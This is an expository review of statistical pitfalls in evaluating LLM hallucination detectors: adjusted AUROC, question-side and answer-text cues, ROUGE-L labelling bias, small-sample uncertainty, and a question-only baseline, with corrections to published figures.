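The area under the adjusted curve is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control with the same covariate value. For hallucinations, it takes three steps to calculate:

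1. Take one wrong answer and find the right answers from the same domain.
2. Work out what share of them have a lower risk score, counting ties as half.
3. Average these shares over all the wrong answers.

This amounts to

AUROC_adjusted = Σ_g a_g AUROC_g,

where AUROC_g is the score within domain g. Domains with more wrong answers count for more, whereas AUROC_within in the earlier formula weights them by their number of pairs. For a predictor that uses only the domain, every AUROC_g is 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.5 however unequal the error rates are. Ready-made software exists, including *ROCnReg* (2020), a package for the statistical language R that estimates pooled, adjusted and covariate-specific curves.

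Adjustment can also raise a score, because pooling groups sometimes lowers it. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a test that was equally accurate at two medical centres but gave higher readings at one. Pooling the results made the test look more accurate than it was at either centre when 83 per cent of people were ill at the centre with the higher readings and 36 per cent at the other, but less accurate when half were ill at both.

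In HalluScan, pooling the datasets seems to raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's. Self-Evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims, has a pooled AUROC of 0.69, and Self-Consistency, which measures agreement among five sampled answers, has 0.64. Combining their published scores for each dataset with the formula above gives adjusted scores of about 0.64 for Self-Evaluation and 0.66 for Self-Consistency. Self-Evaluation's lead disappears without the comparisons between datasets, but the remaining difference is too small to show that Self-Consistency is better.

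An adjusted score is still an average, so it can hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) recorded the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 exam-style questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, which is at chance, in the natural sciences. Someone with a chemistry question would therefore learn very little from the overall score.

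Janes and Pepe also warn against confusing the adjusted AUROC with how much a test improves on predictions from the covariate alone. In the 95-and-5 case above, the domain alone gives an AUROC of 0.95. A probe that ranked every question perfectly within its domain would have an adjusted AUROC of 1, but combining it with the domain could raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.05. A probe can therefore improve only slightly on a question-only predictor and still rank questions very well within domains.

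Such skill does appear in real data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained and tested classifiers within one domain at a time, using the activity of neurons associated with hallucination. The AUROC averaged 0.783 across models and domains, ranging from 0.542 for one model on computer code to 0.929 for another on science. Differences between those domains can't explain these scores, but questions within a domain also differ in ways unrelated to what a particular model knows.

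### Cues in the question

Seo and colleagues list several features of questions that a probe could learn to associate with errors. The most familiar is the question's domain. LLaMA-3-8B got about 54 per cent of ParaRel's simple factual questions right, but its accuracy in individual domains was often close to 0 or 100 per cent. Any predictor that can recognise the domains therefore has a high AUROC, according to the formula for many domains. ParaRel's domains are easy to recognise because many questions share a template.

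The type of question matters too. Someone who guesses the answer to a yes/no question will be right about half the time, but someone who guesses a number will almost always be wrong. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy varied accordingly:

| Type of answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 72.8% |
| Other text | 63.2% |
| Date | 59.7% |
| Named entity | 55.1% |
| Number | 40.1% |

If the five question types were equally common, knowing only a question's type would give an AUROC of 0.62. With only yes/no and numerical questions, in equal numbers, it would give 0.67. Question type is a much weaker cue than ParaRel's domains, but type and subject can overlap. In HalluScan, for example, only the school science questions are multiple-choice, so the subject may seem easy partly because the format is easy.

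Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. In ParaRel, the expected answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so "mathematics" is correct, but it is counted as a hallucination. The same problem will recur with other questions about people's fields of work. A probe can learn to predict an error whenever it detects such a question, which will raise its AUROC because the answer key is incomplete. If someone completed the key, the probe's performance would probably fall. In an extreme example from another dataset, SimpleQuestions, the task is to name a TV action show, and the expected answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. Mintaka mostly avoids this problem because its questions include enough detail that only one answer fits.

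Time-sensitive wording is another clue that a model is likely to answer a question incorrectly. HaluEval, Mintaka and TruthfulQA contain questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" or when the most recent pandemic occurred. Seo and colleagues expect models to do badly on them because models handle time poorly. The answer key can also be wrong, since any fixed answer about Obama's age is out of date within a year. Words like "most recent" would therefore help to predict errors for almost any model.

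The label on an answer to an unanswerable question depends on the marker's rule. Suppose a model answers "Blue" when asked what colour it likes. One marker might accept this, while another might call it a hallucination because a language model has no favourite colour. Either rule, applied consistently, gives all such questions the same label. A probe then only has to recognise that a question is about preferences, which is the same reading task as in SelfAware.

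Seo and colleagues expect differences in difficulty to matter little within a dataset, because its questions tend to be about equally complex. Other results suggest that difficulty matters more, at least on some tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often the wording of a prompt occurred in a model's training data. This count alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.6 for questions without a supporting passage, but it did not help when the answer was in a passage supplied with the question.

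*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared simple features with hidden states on reasoning problems, before the model had stated an answer. Six features of the question, together with the probabilities of the tokens written so far, gave an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states, with 24,576 dimensions, gave 0.683. Adding them to the simple features raised the score by about 0.05. The hidden states therefore contained some information that the simple features lacked, but far less than one might infer from their own score.

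*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), however, found that much of the signal remained after controlling for difficulty. It grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them, and compared right and wrong attempts only within the same group. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks under this control. Four levels of difficulty are rather coarse, and two questions that all three models solved may still differ a lot, but these remaining differences are unlikely to account for all of the 0.74.

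Seo and colleagues suspect that further cues remain undiscovered. Even the known ones are difficult to remove by grouping questions. Mintaka's eight subjects and five answer types make 40 groups, and dividing each by difficulty would make well over a hundred. Many of these would contain too few wrong answers to give a reliable AUROC.

### Five wrong answers in two hundred

The most impressive result in HalluScan is Self-Consistency's AUROC of 0.932 on ARC-Challenge. Only five of the 200 responses were wrong, so each wrong answer carries a fifth of the weight in the AUROC. Moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the result by 0.20.

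Cherif urges caution about the five cases and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.883 to 0.976. This interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same 200 responses. Any errors in these samples come from the original five, so the method can't account for other kinds of error the models would make on further questions.

A second problem, not visible in the pooled figure, is that all five errors on ARC-Challenge came from one of the four models, SmolLM2. The other three have no AUROC there because each model's answers were either all right or all wrong, and five errors in total are too few for any of them to have been all wrong. On SmolLM2's own answers, Self-Consistency scored 0.778.

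The difference between 0.778 and 0.932 comes from mixing models, much as the earlier examples mixed domains. SmolLM2 gave 45 right answers and the other three models gave 150, so 750 of the 975 pairs compare an error by SmolLM2 with a right answer from a different model. A predictor that gave every SmolLM2 answer a high score and every other answer a low one would rank those 750 pairs correctly and tie on the other 225. Its AUROC would be 862.5 / 975 = 0.88, without using the text of any question or answer.

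Having very few right answers causes the same problem as having very few wrong ones. The four models gave only 14 right answers between them on TruthfulQA, though Cherif describes its error rate of 93 per cent as providing ample positive samples. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 0.915 on TruthfulQA is the highest for any single model and dataset. Each of the other three models had at least one right answer there, so this score is based on at most 11 right answers, and quite possibly on three or four.

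*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) shows how uncertain such AUROCs can be. Two small models each answered 200 TriviaQA questions and got 12 and 5 right. The confidence intervals for the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. For the model with 12 right answers, a simple baseline that measures the overlap in wording between sampled answers had the highest AUROC, 0.836. The next detector scored 0.723, but the data could not establish that the baseline was better than the others.

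## How answer texts and scoring rules can give the label away

A detector that judges finished answers can use cues that are not in the question. Some datasets come with prewritten answers, and the wrong ones may differ from the right ones in wording or length. The scoring rule can also be biased towards certain kinds of answer, such as short ones, and a detector can learn that bias instead of how to recognise errors.

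### Answers the model did not write

HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated. To test a probe, researchers feed one of these answers to a model as if the model had written it, and save the hidden states. In this procedure, called teacher forcing, the model doesn't make the mistakes itself. The probe has to distinguish ChatGPT's false answers from the reference answers, and any consistent difference in style between the two will help.

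Scores on such data can be almost perfect. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering part with all three models. A much simpler measurement, attention entropy in the first block of the network, scored between 0.866 and 0.941. Attention entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the text so far, and attention can spread more widely over a longer text. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. Since the first block is also an unlikely place to find recalled facts, attention entropy may reflect little more than length.

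Pairing each question with one right and one wrong answer has the advantage that a detector can't use the question's subject or difficulty to tell the answers apart. But it can't use the model's uncertainty about the question either. If a model is uncertain where Peter I was born, that uncertainty is the same whichever prepared answer comes next. A detector that measures only how much the model's own sampled answers disagree will give both prepared answers the same score, apart from sampling noise, so its AUROC must be about 0.5. No sampling-based detector in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* exceeded 0.55, but on paired data this doesn't show that the model's uncertainty is uninformative.

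### Twenty-two detectors on six corpora

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) set out to measure how much of the field's success comes from prepared answers. They ran 22 detectors with Llama-3.3-70B on six corpora, and a few of the detectors with eleven other models. They class HaluEval, MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, meaning that the model is given a prepared answer. They class the other two corpora as live-generated, meaning that a model writes freely and someone marks the result. These are RAGTruth, where the answers should follow retrieved documents, and HaluBench, which covers several fields.

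For comparison, they used TxtEmb, a control based only on the wording of the answers. They also introduced their own probe, DRIFT, which averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of four upper layers, then feeds the differences between layers to a logistic regression. Their version of SAPLMA replaces the original network with a simpler logistic regression on the last token at one layer. The table gives AUROCs for the control and nine of the detectors.

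| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text control) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
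| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

When Llama wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT scored 0.62 instead of 0.96. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the original score to the prepared answers. That is plausible, but the experiment removed ChatGPT's style and also replaced its deliberately false answers with Llama's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot for other reasons. The 0.62 is the relevant score for self-knowledge, because only in that test does the probe judge the model's own errors.

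The starting figure is also uncertain. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.910 in a table of statistical checks and 0.640 in a table of transfer results. If 0.640 were the right comparison, the fall to 0.62 would be negligible. On MedHallu, its AUROC in the same three tables is 0.55, 0.890 and 0.401. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is odd too, because in other studies equally simple probes detect hallucinations in prepared answers very easily.

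### How the control scores a single answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu define their control as

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights in which rarer words count for more. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words.

The formula gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC is calculated from a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair get the same number, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as with the two copies, so the formula as written can't have produced 0.98.

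Perhaps the control compared each answer with the reference. Every right answer that was itself the reference would then score 1, and nearly every wrong answer would score less. The AUROC would be close to 1 on any corpus built this way, which is consistent with the HaluEval result but not with MedHallu's 0.71. A fair control would train a classifier on the words of single answers and then use it to score new ones. Such a control could produce figures like those in the table, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not describe one, so their 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears.

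They also state that the control explains 81 per cent of the variance in the detectors' AUROCs on teacher-forced corpora. That can't be true of the full table of 22 detectors. The control has only one value per corpus, so it can explain only differences between corpora, which make up about 5 per cent of the variance in that table. On the legal questions, the control scores 0.89 while almost every detector is near 0.5.

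They flag a detector's result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval should therefore be flagged, but the table presents it as the best result free of artefacts. A more basic weakness of the rule is that two detectors can have equal scores but use different cues. A more direct test would be to add the hidden states to a text classifier and measure the improvement.

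### Whose answers are in HaluBench and RAGTruth?

The most favourable result for internal-state detectors in *PARALLAX* is on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach an AUROC of 0.91. DRIFT's 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.889 to 0.938. Across all twelve models, both probes average 0.879 on HaluBench, compared with 0.706 for SAPLMA and 0.669 for DRIFT on TruthfulQA.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the text control is at chance, about 0.50, on live-generated corpora. In their table, it scores 0.77 on HaluBench and has no score for RAGTruth. Wording alone is therefore enough to get well over half the way from chance to DRIFT's score on HaluBench. A version of DRIFT that used only a layer one fifth of the way up the network scored 0.741, so a large part of the signal is already present at that layer.

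There are also reasons to doubt that the models wrote these answers. HaluBench has exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers, but twelve models with different abilities are unlikely to all get half the questions wrong. "Answer expectation", a method that supposedly requires teacher-forced data, scores 0.97 on HaluBench. The probe results also barely depend on the model's size. DRIFT scores 0.900 with both Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B. We would expect similar scores if every model had read the same fixed set of texts. In that case, the 0.91 would show that hidden states are useful for judging answers, but not that they reveal a model's own errors.

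RAGTruth has a similar problem. Its expert labels appeared before Llama-3.3-70B did, so they can't be judgements of that model's answers. If Llama read the original answers, it was reading other systems' work. If it wrote new answers but the old labels were used to score them, the labels may not match the answers, and scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising.

*PARALLAX* reports inconsistent results on RAGTruth. Its text says every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 and calls the corpus unsolved, but its table gives 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, a classifier trained on how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers. The appendix also gives 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method works well on RAGTruth, and it relies on variation among the model's own answers.

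But activation variance also scores 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which casts doubt on its other results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that models repeat popular myths with little variation, so low variance is the warning sign there. However, a classifier trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned that pattern. The low score may come from how they split the data, which balanced the labels but apparently did not keep paired answers together. If the right answer to a question is in the training set and the wrong one is in the test set, a classifier that memorises the question will label the wrong answer as right.

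### Moving a probe to another corpus

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each corpus and tested it on all six.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
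| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

They conclude that probes transfer well between corpora of the same kind, and cite a score of 0.725 for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. But they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live-generated. The scores for transfer between the two live-generated corpora are 0.522 in one direction and 0.307 in the other. A score of 0.307 means the probe misorders most pairs of one right and one wrong answer, as would happen if a turn of phrase was more common in wrong answers in one corpus and in right answers in the other.

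Four of the six probes score below 0.6 even on their own corpus, so their results tell us little about transfer. The HaluBench probe is the most informative. Its score falls from 0.804 on HaluBench to between 0.481 and 0.595 on the other corpora, so what it learned is largely specific to HaluBench.

### One direction in the hidden states

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) examined what probes learn from prepared answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and took the answers from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. Logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and a small neural network did no better.

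They then averaged the hidden states of the factual answers (μ₀) and of the hallucinated ones (μ₁) and took the difference:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Ranking the answers only by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction and trained a linear classifier on what was left, it scored 0.499. They conclude that a single shift between the two averages dominates the signal.

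The collapse to chance is less surprising than it sounds. If u is δ scaled to length 1, removing the direction turns each hidden state h into

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

The difference between the two averages becomes δ − (δ · u)u = 0. A linear classifier relies mainly on such a difference, so it has almost no usable information left.

The other directions can still be important. Suppose a state has two numbers, where the first is the label plus random noise and the second is the same noise. The average states for the two labels differ only in the first number. That number alone is an unreliable guide to the label and the second alone is useless, but subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly. In the real data, too, using all the directions raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952.

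It is harder to say what the direction represents. Lee and colleagues argue that it isn't a superficial feature such as length or style. Answer length alone scored only 0.51 to 0.61, and correcting for it changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. These checks address length but not vocabulary or tone. They also point out that all three models gave the same result, but all three were given the same texts. Their best evidence is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, in which strengthening δ made the model's choices on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test less truthful and removing δ made them more truthful. So the direction affects which answers the model chooses, at least among prepared answers from the dataset the direction came from.

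The directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.12, while the directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of 0.85. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Differences in how each dataset's answers were written would also produce this pattern, since both halves of TruthfulQA come from one source.

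Their own pilot study shows that the 0.952 is weak evidence about detecting a model's own errors. A version of Qwen2.5-7B generated 817 answers to TruthfulQA questions, of which 370 were hallucinated. The direction computed from the prepared answers separated hallucinated answers from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.477, and it was almost at right angles to the direction computed from the model's own answers. A separate probe might still detect the model's own errors, but success on prepared answers is no reason to expect that.

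### Word overlap as an answer key

When a model does write its own answers, someone has to mark them. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a score originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If this series has ℓ words, the answer n and the reference m, the usual version of the score is

F1 = 2ℓ / (m + n).

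A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answered with a correct 12-word sentence ending in that year. That answer scores 2 / 13 = 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

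A detector can therefore do very well by counting words. *The Illusion of Progress* compared labels from ROUGE-L with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference. These are AUROCs for Mistral-7B's answers to real Google searches:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore (spread of hidden states over sampled answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
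| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were on average) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings among sampled answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE-L, counting words beats all three other methods. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, marked 7.8 per cent of these answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0 per cent correct, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted. *The Illusion of Progress* gives perplexity's fall as 45.9 per cent, but that is a percentage of the lower score. The fall is 31 per cent of the original score, which is still large.

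The effect depends on how a model writes. When the prompt included five short sample answers, the AUROC of Mistral's answer length was 0.879 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.664 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity scored higher with GPT-4o-mini's labels (0.789) than with ROUGE-L labels (0.733).

On 200 of Mistral's answers, human markers agreed with GPT-4o-mini much more than with ROUGE-L (agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14). According to the study, these were answers on which the two methods conflicted, so 0.14 would understate how well ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. But both methods have a recall of 0.957, which would be impossible if they disagreed about every answer. The comparison supports using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

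The GPT-4o-mini labels count refusals as hallucinations, which is a flaw when testing self-knowledge. A model that declines to answer because it lacks the fact is doing what self-knowledge should lead it to do. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 search questions, and these refusals make up 27 per cent of its answers labelled as hallucinations. A detector could also raise its score by recognising phrases like "I don't have enough information".

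### Random and systematic marking errors

Not every marking error makes detectors look better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

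measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.74. Random labelling errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so they can't explain a high score. On average, they also leave the order of the detectors unchanged as long as a + b is greater than 1.

Marking errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the detector also uses. Suppose long and short answers are equally likely to be right, but the marking rule rejects every long answer and accepts every short one. A detector that uses only answer length would then have a measured AUROC of 1, although its true AUROC is 0.5.

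Several detectors unintentionally depend on answer length. A common confidence measure is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer only 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods with seven scoring rules, four models and four datasets. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with the other methods when the scoring rule compared words or general similarity, but came last when another language model judged correctness.

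Trained probes are especially vulnerable because they can also learn the marking errors, as with ParaRel's incomplete answer key. If certain questions lead a model to write long answers, a probe can learn to predict a "hallucination" label before the model starts answering.

Using models as judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Santilli and colleagues compared scoring methods on 450 answers that people had marked, and found that model-based judges agreed most closely with the human marks. But they warn that using the same model as judge and as part of the detector can inflate the score, because the two may make the same mistakes. This risk applies to any test of self-judgement that compares a model's verdict on its own answer with a verdict from the same model.

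Answer length also remains a real cue when the labels are better. With GPT-4o-mini's labels and example answers in the prompt, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama using only the variation in length across ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy, which needs a second model to compare the answers' meanings, reached 0.773. Wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable in length, and a detector can measure both without access to hidden states.

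## Estimating how much the question alone predicts

A forecast made before the model answers can still use any cue in the question. Nobody can list all of these cues, so the practical approach is to train a predictor that sees only the question and measure how well it does. Watson, Cho and Srishankar built such a predictor, HalluciBot, as a practical tool in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*. It estimates how likely a query is to lead to a hallucination, without running any large language model when the query arrives.

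In *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their paper discussed above, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used the same idea to examine datasets. They call the score of a question-only predictor the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) and subtract it from the score of an ordinary probe.

### The procedure

Calculating AQE and the difference takes five steps:

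1. LLaMA-3-8B answers every question in a dataset, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. A sentence encoder called sBERT turns the text of each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA.
3. A small classifier learns to predict LLaMA's errors from these embeddings.
4. The classifier's score on the test questions is the AQE.
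5. A probe with the same design learns to predict the same errors from LLaMA's hidden state, taken where the answer is about to begin. Its score minus the AQE is the estimated contribution of self-awareness.

In symbols, the probe φ works from LLaMA's state s, and the other classifier φ′ works from the encoder's embedding s′. If A is the score, then

AQE = A(φ′(s′))

estimated model-side contribution = A(φ(s)) − A(φ′(s′)).

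Seo and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so chance is 50. On ParaRel, the probe scores 88.76. The question-only classifier, which has no access to LLaMA's hidden states, scores 82.61, only 6.15 points lower.

### Results on six datasets

Five of the datasets ask for short answers. The sixth, Explain, which Seo and colleagues created, asks for a description of a person, place or other subject. The last column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the more common outcome, calculated from the share of correct answers.

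| Dataset | LLaMA's right answers (%) | AQE (AUROC × 100) | AQE (accuracy, %) | Always the same guess (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 54.3 | 82.6 | 73.3 | 54.3 |
| Mintaka | 55.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| HaluEval | 37.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 |
| SimpleQuestions | 19.1 | 68.1 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Explain | 31.6 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 68.4 |

Measured by AUROC, the question is informative in every dataset, but AQE passes 80 only on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues write that a model can easily pass 70 on many of these datasets without any self-awareness, though the question alone passes 70 only on ParaRel and, barely, HotpotQA. On the other four, it reaches between 66.7 and 69.4, so it can account for part of a score above 80 but not all of it.

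Seo and colleagues also note that AQE accuracy is higher than the share of right answers in every dataset, and they take this as a sign that the classifier has learned more than how common right answers are. But most answers are wrong in four of the datasets, so AQE should be compared with a classifier that always predicts the more common label ("right" for ParaRel and Mintaka, "wrong" for the other four). AQE accuracy is higher than that baseline by 19 points on ParaRel, 8 on Mintaka, 6 on HaluEval, 5 on HotpotQA and only 1 on SimpleQuestions. On Explain it is nearly 3 points lower.

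The Explain result may be a misprint. A second table of AQE values repeats the 31.63 per cent of right answers but gives the share of wrong ones as 57.66 per cent, not 68.36. Only 68.36 is consistent with 31.63, but 57.66 may be the true figure, because it is also the accuracy, on the same dataset, of a method that uses only LLaMA's confidence. That method's AUROC was 49.45, no better than chance, so it would do best by calling every answer wrong, and its accuracy would then equal the share of wrong answers. Similarly, for LLaMA-3-70B, 55.71 is both the share of right answers and the accuracy of the confidence method. If 57.66 is correct, AQE accuracy on Explain is 8 points better than always guessing the same answer.

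### Correcting the published differences

Seo and colleagues report probe scores for the four datasets that they could also refine by question type or domain. Two of the four differences they list for the plain probe do not match their own AQE values.

| Dataset | Probe | AQE | Printed difference | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Mintaka | 77.09 | 66.67 | 8.54 | 10.42 |
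| HotpotQA | 80.58 | 70.14 | 12.21 | 10.44 |
| Explain | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 | 15.28 |

Mintaka's 8.54 is 77.09 − 68.55, but 68.55 is HaluEval's AQE, measured by accuracy rather than AUROC. HotpotQA's 12.21 also depends on a HaluEval score. The second table of AQE values repeats HaluEval's two scores, 68.55 and 68.37, in the HotpotQA column, and Seo and colleagues subtracted 68.37.

Other printed differences have smaller errors, of exactly 1 point each. On Explain, the differences for two methods that combine the probe with confidence are too large. On the unmodified ParaRel, all three differences for LLaMA-3-70B are too small, so the plain probe's 2.90 should be 3.90.

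The main findings hold after these corrections. The probe still beats the question-only classifier on all four datasets, and the difference is still smallest on ParaRel. With the larger model, the corrected differences are 3.90 on ParaRel, 10.68 on Mintaka, 10.63 on HotpotQA and 16.00 on Explain. The gap between Mintaka and HotpotQA is now too small to need explaining.

The abstract of a later version, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*, makes the stronger claim that existing detection methods "rely heavily on benchmark hacking", its term for scoring well through cues in the questions. AQE can't establish that by itself, because it measures how well a predictor could do with the question alone, and a probe that scores 88.76 might reach that score in another way. To find out whether the probe relies on the cues, researchers have to remove them and see whether its score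 falls.

### Do the scores add up?

The subtraction rests on the assumption that the score from both kinds of information is roughly the sum of the separate scores:

A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q)) + A(φ(s_M)).

The formula can't be literally true for AUROC, because two useless predictors that score 0.5 each would have to score 1 together. It makes more sense if A is the amount by which the AUROC exceeds 0.5. On ParaRel, the question would then contribute 0.326 and the model 0.062, for a total of 0.388.

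Even these amounts don't generally add up, because AUROC can't go above 1 and gains become harder to make near the top. Suppose that two independent signals each have an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that each signal follows a bell curve among the right answers and another of the same width among the wrong ones. The AUROC then depends only on how far apart the two curves are. If z is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share of cases equal to the AUROC lies (z = 0 for an AUROC of 0.5, and 0.84 for 0.80), the best combination of the two signals has

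z_both² = z_Q² + z_M².

Here z_both is √(0.84² + 0.84²) = 1.19, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. Subtracting the first signal's AUROC of 0.80 would leave 0.08 for the second signal, although the second signal's AUROC on its own is 0.30 above chance.

The formula also works backwards. From the AQE and the probe's score, we can calculate how good the model-side signal would have to be on its own:

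| Dataset | Difference in AUROC | Implied AUROC of the model-side signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Mintaka | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Explain | 0.15 | 0.81 |

ParaRel has the smallest difference but the second-strongest implied signal. The last column is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the signals are independent or follow bell curves. But it shows that a small difference doesn't mean a probe detected little model-side information, so the differences can't be used to rank datasets by how much self-awareness they reveal.

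Real data show the same ceiling. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add to everything visible from outside the model, including the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They used two cybersecurity tasks and detected errors in finished answers rather than predicting them beforehand. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to supply the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. A response counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

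On the catalogue task, a classifier that used only the catalogue numbers in Qwen's responses had an AUROC of 0.983. Adding hidden states to the full set of visible information raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple choice. Hidden states alone did better on the catalogue task than on multiple choice, but adding them helped less because the visible information was already nearly sufficient for the catalogue task.

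AQE subtracts the scores of two separate classifiers, which can score the same while making different mistakes. Li, Ma and Wang's design also avoids this weakness by comparing a predictor with and without hidden states on the same test questions. They checked that their combined baseline was at most 0.02 worse than any single source of information in it, since a badly built baseline would make the hidden states look more useful than they are.

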